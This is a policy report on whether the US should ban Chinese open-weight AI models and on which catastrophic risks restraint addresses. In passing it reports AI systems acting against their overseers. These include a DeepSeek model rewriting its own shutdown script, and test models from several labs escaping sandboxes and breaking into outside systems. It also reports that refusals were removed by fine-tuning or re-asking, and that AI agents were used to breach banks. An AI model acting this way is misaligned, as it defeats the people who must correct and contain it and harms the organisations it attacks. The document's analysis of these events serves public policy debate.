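# Restraint on dangerous AI models between rival states: acting alone or by agreement

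## Use, release and development: what states can restrain

Restraint on dangerous AI models means any limit that a government sets on how people use, publish or build AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Privacy, copyright and jobs, which also occupy AI regulators, are separate matters. Restraint matters most between the United States and China, whose companies make nearly all of the world's strongest models. It is unilateral if one government sets a limit without a matching commitment from the other, and coordinated if both accept matching limits, each on condition that the other keeps them too.

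### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

Once training is over, a large language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that producing them takes a great deal of computing. Copying them is no harder than copying any other large file, and this difference in effort causes much of the difficulty for governments.

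A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Users of such a hosted, or closed, model send text and get text back, but never hold the model itself. The developer can instead publish the weights, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model. People often call these open-weight models "open-source", but Özcan and colleagues think the term overstates how open they are, since many releases leave out the training data or the full code, leaving outsiders able to modify the model but not rebuild it from scratch.

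A model's host can watch for misuse, improve safeguards as people find holes in them, cut off a user or withdraw the model altogether, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government. Publishing the weights permanently ends this control, because copies then sit on private machines that nobody monitors. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, stays in the weights, but anyone who has them can undo it by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples. Sometimes fine-tuning is unnecessary. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

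CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, takes the same view of open-weight models in general. Users who run their own copy can get around a model's safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass its rules). Licence terms are a weak substitute. Meta's licence explicitly prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people in China allegedly used them for military purposes anyway.

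People who download a model's weights get it without the guardrails that the provider runs on its servers. One test gives an idea of how much protection they lose. In late November 2026, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

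Releasing a model's weights can still be the right choice. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient data to anyone, and no provider can change or discontinue the model it uses. AISI also points out that some safety research is impossible without the weights.

### Three things a state can restrain

A government that wants to hold back a risky model can aim at its use, its release or the development of stronger ones.

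Limits on use govern who may run a model within a state's borders, and for what purpose. China has had such a limit for years. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* notes that any developer, foreign or domestic, must submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it passes the country's content controls before offering it to the Chinese public.

Limits on release govern whether a developer may release a model, and in what form. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company will test every candidate for open release without the server-side guardrails and sort it into one of three tiers. A model weaker than the best existing open-weight model can be released after the ordinary safety checks.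 A model that matches the best hosted models can be released only if the evaluation shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines. A state rule would be more binding than this policy, which DeepSeek set itself and can change. The Chinese government proposed new export controls on AI in October 2026. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could stop the outflow of open models but had not yet done so.

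Limits on development govern whether anyone trains stronger models at all. Two examples from late 2026 come from companies rather than states. OpenAI disclosed on November 18 that it had paused internal training in order to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic moved pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January.

A limit early in this chain also covers the later stages, since nobody can release or use a model that nobody has trained, but a limit on a later stage doesn't restrict the earlier ones. The table shows what four measures directly forbid, and where. Here, a foreign-model ban means a national rule that forbids or blocks domestic use of AI models made in a rival state.

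| Measure | Use | Release | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-model ban by the United States | Chinese models, inside the United States | No limit | No limit |
| Release rule by China | No limit | Chinese models, for users everywhere | No limit |
| Domestic slowdown by the United States | No limit | No limit on models that already exist | Inside the United States |
| Bilateral pause | Only if the two states add it | Only if the two states add it | In both countries |

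The table leaves out indirect effects. For instance, a ban might reduce a Chinese developer's revenue, and a slowdown in the United States would eventually mean fewer American releases. But the first two rows already show a problem for Washington, which can forbid Americans to run a Chinese model but, short of sanctions or diplomatic pressure, must rely on Beijing to keep a Chinese company from publishing one.

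### Four routes to catastrophe

DeepSeek's policy names cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control as its key risk areas, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. These are kinds of harm, but for restraint between states it is more useful to ask who does the damage and where the model is at the time.

**Misuse by third parties** occurs when a criminal group, terrorist cell or individual does harm with a model that someone else made. Drawing on the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, Özcan and colleagues expected future models to considerably help motivated people of average expertise create new pathogens or automate cyberattacks. They also wrote, in July 2025, that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet happened, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety.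 Safeguards also differ between models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with.

**Loss of control in a developer's hands.** This route needs no release. A company trains or tests a system, and the system acts against the company's intentions in ways that the staff fail to notice or cannot stop. In July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Anthropic later reported that its own models had got onto the open internet and attacked the security systems of three organisations. Neither company knew at the time, Just Security stresses; they found out days or weeks afterwards. These incidents were a long way from catastrophe, but they happened at two leading American developers, with closed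 models. (Hugging Face's staff first asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion. It refused, because its guardrails treated the request as hacking, and they ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead.)

**Use by a state against its rival.** A government applies a stronger model to cyberattack, weapons or intelligence to gain a decisive military advantage. It can do so while keeping the model secret. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), accepts as real the risk that authoritarian governments might use superior AI to "entrench permanent military superiority". Rostoum also expects China to reach advanced capability within a handful of years whatever Washington does. Chinese planners have at least as much reason to worry about American models, which are ahead.

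**Hidden faults or tampering in infrastructure.** Once banks, power companies and hospitals build the same model into their systems, they all share its flaws. Some flaws may be accidental. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often missed the change. A developer could also deliberately train a model to behave normally until some trigger appears, either on its own initiative or under pressure from a state. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports security weaknesses that may endanger users and US national security, a less serious charge than sabotage. The problem is not limited to open or Chinese models. More than 20 American technology companies argued in a joint letter in the summer of 2026 that closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders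 cannot detect.

### The two rivals in late 2026

The leading American models are mostly closed, while the strongest Chinese ones are mostly open-weight. In data compiled up to May 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group, the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are available only through an API, whereas DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish their weights. But OpenAI has also released a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and the Chinese company Alibaba offers some of its larger Qwen models only through an API.

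A Chinese limit on development would also have to bind many more firms than an American one. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China. The Chinese firms have much less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax combined.

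China's openness with AI models is partly state policy, and it could change. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, but also for stronger risk awareness and for AI that stays secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this combination as a familiar formula in which the government admits that development and security can conflict but insists on both.

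On July 16, the day before Xi spoke, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI set off the American debate when it put Kimi K3 online, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day the model had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for front-end coding, which The Wire China describes as a first for a Chinese model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 also beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on a broader ranking of text models, at a 40% lower price. Until Moonshot published the weights on July 27, it could still have added filters, closed accounts or taken the model down, but it could no longer do this to copies other people had downloaded.

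American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, that is, training K3 on Fable 5's outputs, and some suggested banning Chinese models. Moonshot denied the accusation. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the dates made it unlikely that Fable 5 had contributed anything to K3.

Four days before K3's weights came out, the British and American institutes published a joint test of its hacking ability, in which it did much worse than on the leaderboards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. The testers also gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, where an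 attacker can run any program on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison. K3's safeguards were on, but they did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### How large the gap is

Recent estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones run from about three months to about eight. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported. The newest estimates are the lowest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was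 93 days behind on December 3.

The lag is longer for hacking. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the lag at six to seven months for a later Zhipu model.

The estimates differ partly because they use different methods. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score and finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. By that count, K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it was released on November 4. The other 29 days are the time that passed before December 3 without a stronger open-weight model. The count also omits private models, which may have reached the same scores earlier. Other measures make the gap look trivial. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart in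 performance. That same month, CAISI was testing the model it placed eight months behind.

The same lag in months can also represent different gaps in capability. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models in early 2026, or 8 points on its capability index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are separated by roughly the same number of points, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

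The gap between open and closed models is not quite the same as the gap between China and the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, so an American company that wants open weights but avoids Chinese models gives up about three months of progress compared with using them. Judging by the models the public can see, China seems to trail the United States in late 2026 by three or four months in general ability and by up to seven months in hacking.

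Because the lead is so short, an American government has to account for Chinese developers in any policy on risky models. This raises three questions. Would a US ban on Chinese models lower the chance of catastrophe, given that it would limit use in only one country, without removing the weights or stopping their developers? How does each government's best choice depend on what it expects the other to do, especially when a dangerous capability comes within reach? And when could both governments hold back together, each confident enough that the other was actually doing so?

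## How a national ban on foreign AI models works

The United States had no general ban on Chinese AI models in early December 2026. An American company could download Kimi K3, alter it and sell a product built on it without government approval. However, the Defense Department and other agencies already prohibited Chinese models in their own systems, as MacCarthy noted in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026), and policymakers were debating how far to extend the prohibition and by what legal route. MacCarthy relays a list of possible routes from the industry analyst Paul Triolo, most of which would bind far fewer people than a general ban.

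### The legal instruments

A procurement ban is the easiest to impose, because the government only sets terms for itself and its suppliers. It forbids agencies to buy or run Chinese models. It can also forbid contractors to use them, though how far that reaches depends on the wording. Senator Tom Cotton wanted to bar agencies and contractors from using Chinese models, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. Two House committees later proposed a ban on using them for federal contract work, which would apparently still let an aircraft maker use Alibaba's Qwen to answer questions from airlines. Neither version covers companies that sell nothing to the federal government.

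The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which nobody may export certain American goods, software or technology without a licence. In 2025 the department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories. A listing would not necessarily stop Americans from using their published models, although *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes it as effectively blocking American access to their technology. Zhipu is on the list, yet Hugging Face's staff ran its GLM-5.2 on their own machines in July, since downloading a published file exports nothing to Zhipu. A listing can still hurt the developer by cutting it off from American chips. New rules in November also made those chips harder to use remotely, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

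A president could go further with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can forbid everyone under American jurisdiction to deal in property in which a named foreign company has an interest. OODA Loop's *China's AI for All Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the United States could sanction foreign models found to be stealing American intellectual property, adding "You can't use counterfeit goods". But Congress exempted information and informational materials from the law, and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration from banning TikTok. A company could argue that freely published model weights are exempt too. Sanctions also work best at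 stopping payments, and many American users of Chinese models pay the developer nothing.

Since 2019, supply-chain rules have also let the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information and communications technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries, including China. In 2024 it used them to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans and from sending updates to existing customers. People who had already installed the software could legally keep using it, but antivirus software is soon worthless without updates. Model weights keep working without them, so a similar order against Moonshot would do little about existing copies of K3 unless it also forbade American companies to run or host them.

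A ban for critical infrastructure would apply only to the riskier functions of operators such as power companies, water utilities and banks. A power company might have to keep Chinese models out of its grid controls but could still use one to answer customers' emails. It would also have to find out which models its suppliers had built into the software it buys.

Official warnings can make using a product embarrassing or hard to defend after an accident, but a company that doesn't mind can still legally use it. In June the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issue alerts about such systems.

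### Blocking a service, finding a file

A government can cut off access to a hosted model by ordering internet providers to block the developer's servers, app stores to drop its app and banks to refuse its payments. These orders don't stop people from running an open-weight model they have already copied.

Copies of foreign models also appear under new names. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot and sold it under its own brand. The connection became public only after an independent developer identified the base model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Inspectors would have many models to check. Hugging Face hosts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, according to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*.

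Tracing payments doesn't help much to detect the use of foreign models either. Airbnb and DoorDash told congressional investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. Airbnb runs its versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. The committees said this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, but it also makes the company's use hard for outsiders to detect.

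It is more practical to enforce a rule at the sites where people download the files. MacCarthy, who opposes a ban, suggests that cloud providers, GitHub and Hugging Face should have to check that a foreign open model has passed an American safety certification before they host it. A government could enforce an outright ban through the same hosts. This would stop casual downloads and leave large companies with little excuse for ignorance, but it would not affect copies on private disks or on websites abroad. A ban would therefore mostly bind companies that are audited and have customers and contracts to lose. Someone who intends to break the law could keep a renamed copy with little fear of discovery.

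The chairmen of the two House committees compare Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The comparison explains well how dependence can grow, but it is less useful for understanding how to remove the models. A Huawei radio sits on a known tower, so an official can list it, pay for a new one and check that the old one is gone. The chairmen write that tracing a model's derivatives is far harder.

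But once a company knows where a model is, replacing it can be quicker than replacing a radio. DoorDash said it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system might take six months. A "rip and replace" programme for AI would therefore spend less on replacements and more on searching, and nobody could certify that the search had found every model.

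### From Kimi K3 to the disclosure plan

The House investigation began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere. The administration's push came after Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on July 16. Within four days, the press was reporting that officials were again considering limits on Chinese models through regulatory pressure, procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings. These measures could discourage companies from using the models without an outright ban. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reported on July 20 that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

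American technology companies responded with a letter on July 27, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. They defended open-weight models without mentioning China, as CNAS (2026) pointed out in August. A letter on the same subject published by Microsoft (2026) gives the economic reasons. Start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on advanced open models without training their own or paying frontier prices, and the signatories think American leadership depends on AI spreading into every sector. These arguments support open weights in general, and they count against a ban on Chinese models only while American open-weight models are a poor substitute.

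By early September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory about distillation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale campaigns to copy abilities from American frontier models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The finding supports the kind of sanctions Bessent had threatened in July. But the accusation is about how the developers built their models, and doesn't by itself show that the models are dangerous to use.

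By November the administration was considering something much milder. Reuters reported on November 18, in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage companies from using them without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration. According to 商傳媒's *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026), Airbnb replied that the vast majority of its AI use relied on American models, and the Chinese embassy objected to turning trade and technology into political issues.

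President Trump then met Xi in Shenzhen and struck a warm tone. The House chairmen published their report on November 20, hours after Trump's return, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The disclosure plan had not become a rule by early December.

### What the House committees found and recommended

*Beijing's AI Playbook*, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China, finds that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, in ways that are hard to track. These models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the previous year. Airbnb uses one version of Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed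 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

Other measures of adoption vary, and most of the public figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many models. In July, MacCarthy cited an estimate that Chinese open models had more than a third of enterprise use on OpenRouter, while OODA Loop put their share of American companies' use at nearly 60%. Neither number describes the whole economy. Developers who use a marketplace probably care more about price than a bank with a long contract does, and OpenRouter's data leaves out companies that run models on their own servers.

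The committees blame the lack of an American competitor for much of this. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. They also report growing danger. In September an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits without human help. The model originally refused roughly 95% of harmful requests. Removing most of its safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut the refusal rate to between 3% and 6%.

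The chairmen make 12 recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing what is running, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, imposing costs on illicit extraction, and setting durable rules with allies. The measures they call for include:

- a national initiative for American open-weight models, with federal computing resources for their developers and a presidential instruction to agencies to use the products;
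- a standard for recording a model's origin, and an "AI bill of materials" that tells buyers which models are inside a product;
- a bar on Chinese-developed models in federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process;
- a bar on Chinese-developed models in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure;
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models;
- scrutiny of American firms that sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories.

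These measures stop well short of a general ban. Airbnb could keep using Qwen for customer service. Neither IANS nor Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, mentions a call to bar private companies in general from using Chinese models. Such a call would also have been hard to reconcile with the committees' finding that American developers don't yet offer businesses a comparable open-weight model.

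### China's approval rule

A foreign model is legal in the United States until someone forbids it, but in China it first needs clearance from the Cyberspace Administration. MacCarthy reports that China has not approved any American model, and American AI companies officially don't serve users there. China therefore already has much of what American officials are debating. It got there through a system for controlling content, in which officials don't have to show that a foreign model is dangerous.

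The Chinese system has gaps too. It covers only services offered to the public, so it does not apply to a company that runs American open weights just for its own staff. Another gap is leakage, the shift of a restricted activity to people or places that the restriction does not cover. Chinese researchers and company experts use hosted American models through proxies abroad, and the authorities have tacitly tolerated it. Even a hosted model is hard to keep out of a country unless the government is willing to pursue the people who use it. Beijing may be becoming more willing, since by July it had told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that it said allowed American surveillance. MacCarthy thinks China could easily adapt its content review to test models for safety.

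### The case for a ban and the case against

Those who want tighter limits don't think the government should wait for proof of harm. Cotton warns in his letter that Chinese open-weight models may contain backdoors, hidden behaviours that a developer can trigger later, and that auditing offers only limited assurance against them. Fedasiuk (2026) stresses in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that the developers are also subject to China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges them to assist the state. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies doubts that the market will correct the problem, because companies and utilities will always put a lower upfront price ahead of security. If all three are right, evidence of harm might appear only after the models were in wide use, and an early ban would be much cheaper than a late one.

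The chairmen add that cheap models can become expensive once customers depend on them. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. This argument is weaker for open-weight models than it was for telecoms equipment, because a company can keep running a model it has already downloaded, although it may fall behind if it can't get the next one.

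Opponents mostly object to the economic harm a ban could do. Uko reports that critics fear it would stifle innovation and encourage monopolies, since it would remove the cheapest competitors to a few American companies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the security concerns and said that excellent open-source models "should be used". Nvidia gains when more companies use AI models, because it sells the chips that run them. CNAS takes the risks more seriously but rejects both a ban and inaction. It wants better evidence about the models and direct action to weaken China's AI developers.

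To keep a domestic ban from handing foreign markets to Chinese developers, American officials might try to organise a worldwide boycott, as they did with Huawei. But Washington has also used export controls to decide who may use American models. MacCarthy objects that foreign governments that have seen this will be reluctant to give up Chinese models and rely on American ones they could lose access to overnight.

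## Which catastrophic risks a ban reduces and which it leaves

If the United States banned Chinese AI models outright and nearly every American company obeyed, the ban would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe from hidden faults in American infrastructure and slightly reduce the risk from criminals and terrorists. It would do almost nothing about risks that arise inside laboratories and armed forces.

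### Hidden faults at home

If a power company doesn't run a Chinese model, a backdoor in that model can't shut down the company's part of the grid. This protection works even if nobody finds the backdoor, which matters because ordinary tests may miss it.

The public evidence so far suggests accidental flaws in Chinese models rather than sabotage. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended this, and it may be a side effect of training the model to follow the party line. Chinese models are also unusually susceptible to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. If a bank's AI agents read customers'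 emails, an accidental weakness of this kind could do as much damage as a deliberate one.

A narrow ban would bring most of the benefit. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, has a bill that would extend the order to every model from an adversary country. Adding a similar rule for power, water and banking would cover most of the systems whose failure could kill people. Extending the ban to uses such as Airbnb's customer service would do very little to prevent a catastrophe.

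*Test, Standardize, Restrict* warns that code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor, and that two major coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated models from Zhipu. This is a good reason to inspect the code that contractors and utilities buy, whichever model wrote it, but a weaker reason to ban the model for everyone.

A general ban could also create a shared weakness. According to CEPA, the American technology companies that defended open models in July argued that relying on a handful of closed systems creates single points of failure. If a ban pushed most banks onto the same two American models, one flaw could affect them all at once.

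### Attackers and the South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, someone used AI agents to break into South Korean banks. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the attacks exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. The attacker mainly used ARTEX, an open-source Chinese program in which AI agents carry out penetration tests, the simulated break-ins that companies use to find holes in their own defences. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's v4.1-flash model. At one bank the attacker got into a service that brokers use to check on loan applications, and at another into a mobile system for employees.

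Customers were apparently alarmed. Demand deposits at the country's five largest lenders fell about 3%, from 675.5 trillion won on September 30 to 655.4 trillion on October 11, according to Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*. Some of that money may have moved for other reasons, and a data theft is much less serious than a catastrophe. But the case is a concrete example of the misuse a ban would have to prevent.

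The chairmen of the two House committees call the attacks on South Korean banks an early warning for the United States, but an American ban would probably not have stopped any part of them. CrowdStrike, which investigated the attacks, traced the attacker's main infrastructure to a server in Hong Kong and judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) adds that the attacker's identity remained unconfirmed. A South Korean ban would have been no more useful, because it would have restricted the banks and not the attacker, who supplied the model.

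The attacker also used American products. Besides DeepSeek, CrowdStrike found Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 running in Claude Code sessions. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and the attacker asked Claude where to find Telegram groups that sell stolen Korean data. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a spying operation by other hackers that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. If one model became unavailable, attackers like these could switch to others.

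Attackers may not need to download a model at all. CrowdStrike thinks the bank attacker reached DeepSeek through a company that resells API access, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). In principle, whoever hosted the model could have noticed the attack and closed the account. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to stop abuse. But an attacker who lost a hosted account could switch to a private copy of the weights, which no provider monitors.

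Mark MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks this objection is overstated and compares it with the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Many countries banned guns and became safer. Attackers need a source for the weights and computers to run them on, and American law can reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

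A ban would probably stop some careless attackers and delay a few others. Few people can run Kimi K3 at home, because its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, and renting servers usually leaves a record of the renter's name and payment. However, a competent criminal can rent servers in another country, and MacCarthy accepts that offshore facilities are the real enforcement problem.

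### Defenders and the Hugging Face intrusion

A ban would also take tools away from people who defend computer networks. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, they left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff wanted AI agents to read the whole log and work out what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched. This meant submitting real attack commands, which the guardrails on the hosted models blocked. Fortune (2026) later identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff then used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and did in hours what would usually take days. Running it themselves also kept the credentials in the log inside the company.

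Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that Hugging Face could not legally have used GLM-5.2 under a ban. US policy would have denied an American company its best available defence against American models.

A ban could avoid this problem by including a waiver for security work, and Hugging Face might have managed with a weaker American open-weight model. Anthropic could also give verified defenders a version with fewer guardrails. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. But all of these arrangements take time to set up, and a company can't wait for a waiver during a break-in. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an attack. A government that wanted a ban would need to provide the substitutes first.

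South Korean authorities also concluded that their banks needed more AI for defence. After the breaches, they considered relaxing the rules that keep banks' networks separate (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

The benefit to defenders may be much smaller in biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried in a late July 2026 post for the company that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If so, open models would help attackers far more than defenders.

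### Laboratories and armed forces

Amodei nevertheless opposes a ban on Chinese open-weight models. He wrote the post partly to answer critics who had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, and he explains in it why a ban would address neither of his main fears.

The first fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, builds stronger models than the United States has and uses them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Whether American businesses use Chinese models does not affect this risk. The most dangerous model may be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security ministry. The second fear is that someone uses a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that the model itself has serious alignment problems. Amodei thinks open-weight models from any country may well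 increase these risks, but that a ban would restrict the wrong people, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Anthropic sells closed models and would gain customers from a ban, so its opposition deserves some credit. But Anthropic also wants the government to crack down on distillation, and an essay in Just Security suggests that the company hopes to use unproven accusations to exclude its Chinese competitors indirectly. Even if that is true, it doesn't affect Amodei's argument about who a ban would bind.

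An American ban on Chinese models wouldn't make laboratories in either country more careful. Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment too, although it did not break into anyone else's systems, as MacCarthy notes. During a hacking test, a contractor's configuration mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on August 5, nearly four weeks after it had opened the model to the public. A ban would not have prevented either incident.

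A ban might even make an accident in an American laboratory more likely. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics disputes this. If Ball is right, a ban would bring more money to the leading American developers and speed them up. That is a drawback for anyone worried about loss of control, though people who mainly want the United States to stay ahead will welcome it.

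### Adding up the routes

A simple formula puts these judgements together:

$$\text{fall in total risk} = \sum_i s_i f_i$$

Here *s* is the share of today's catastrophic risk that comes through a given route, and *f* is the fraction of that share that the ban removes. The numbers in the table are invented, since nobody has good estimates. The table splits the risk of loss of control between the two countries.

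| Route | Share of total risk | Fraction the ban removes | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by third parties | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Loss of control in the rival's laboratories | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Loss of control in a country's own laboratories | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden faults in foreign models used at home | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| All routes | 100% | | 6% |

The ban would lower a 10% chance of catastrophe to 9.4%. The table leaves out a rival state's deliberate use of AI, on which a ban also has little effect. If that made up a fifth of the total risk and the other shares shrank in proportion, the ban would remove only 4.8% of the total.

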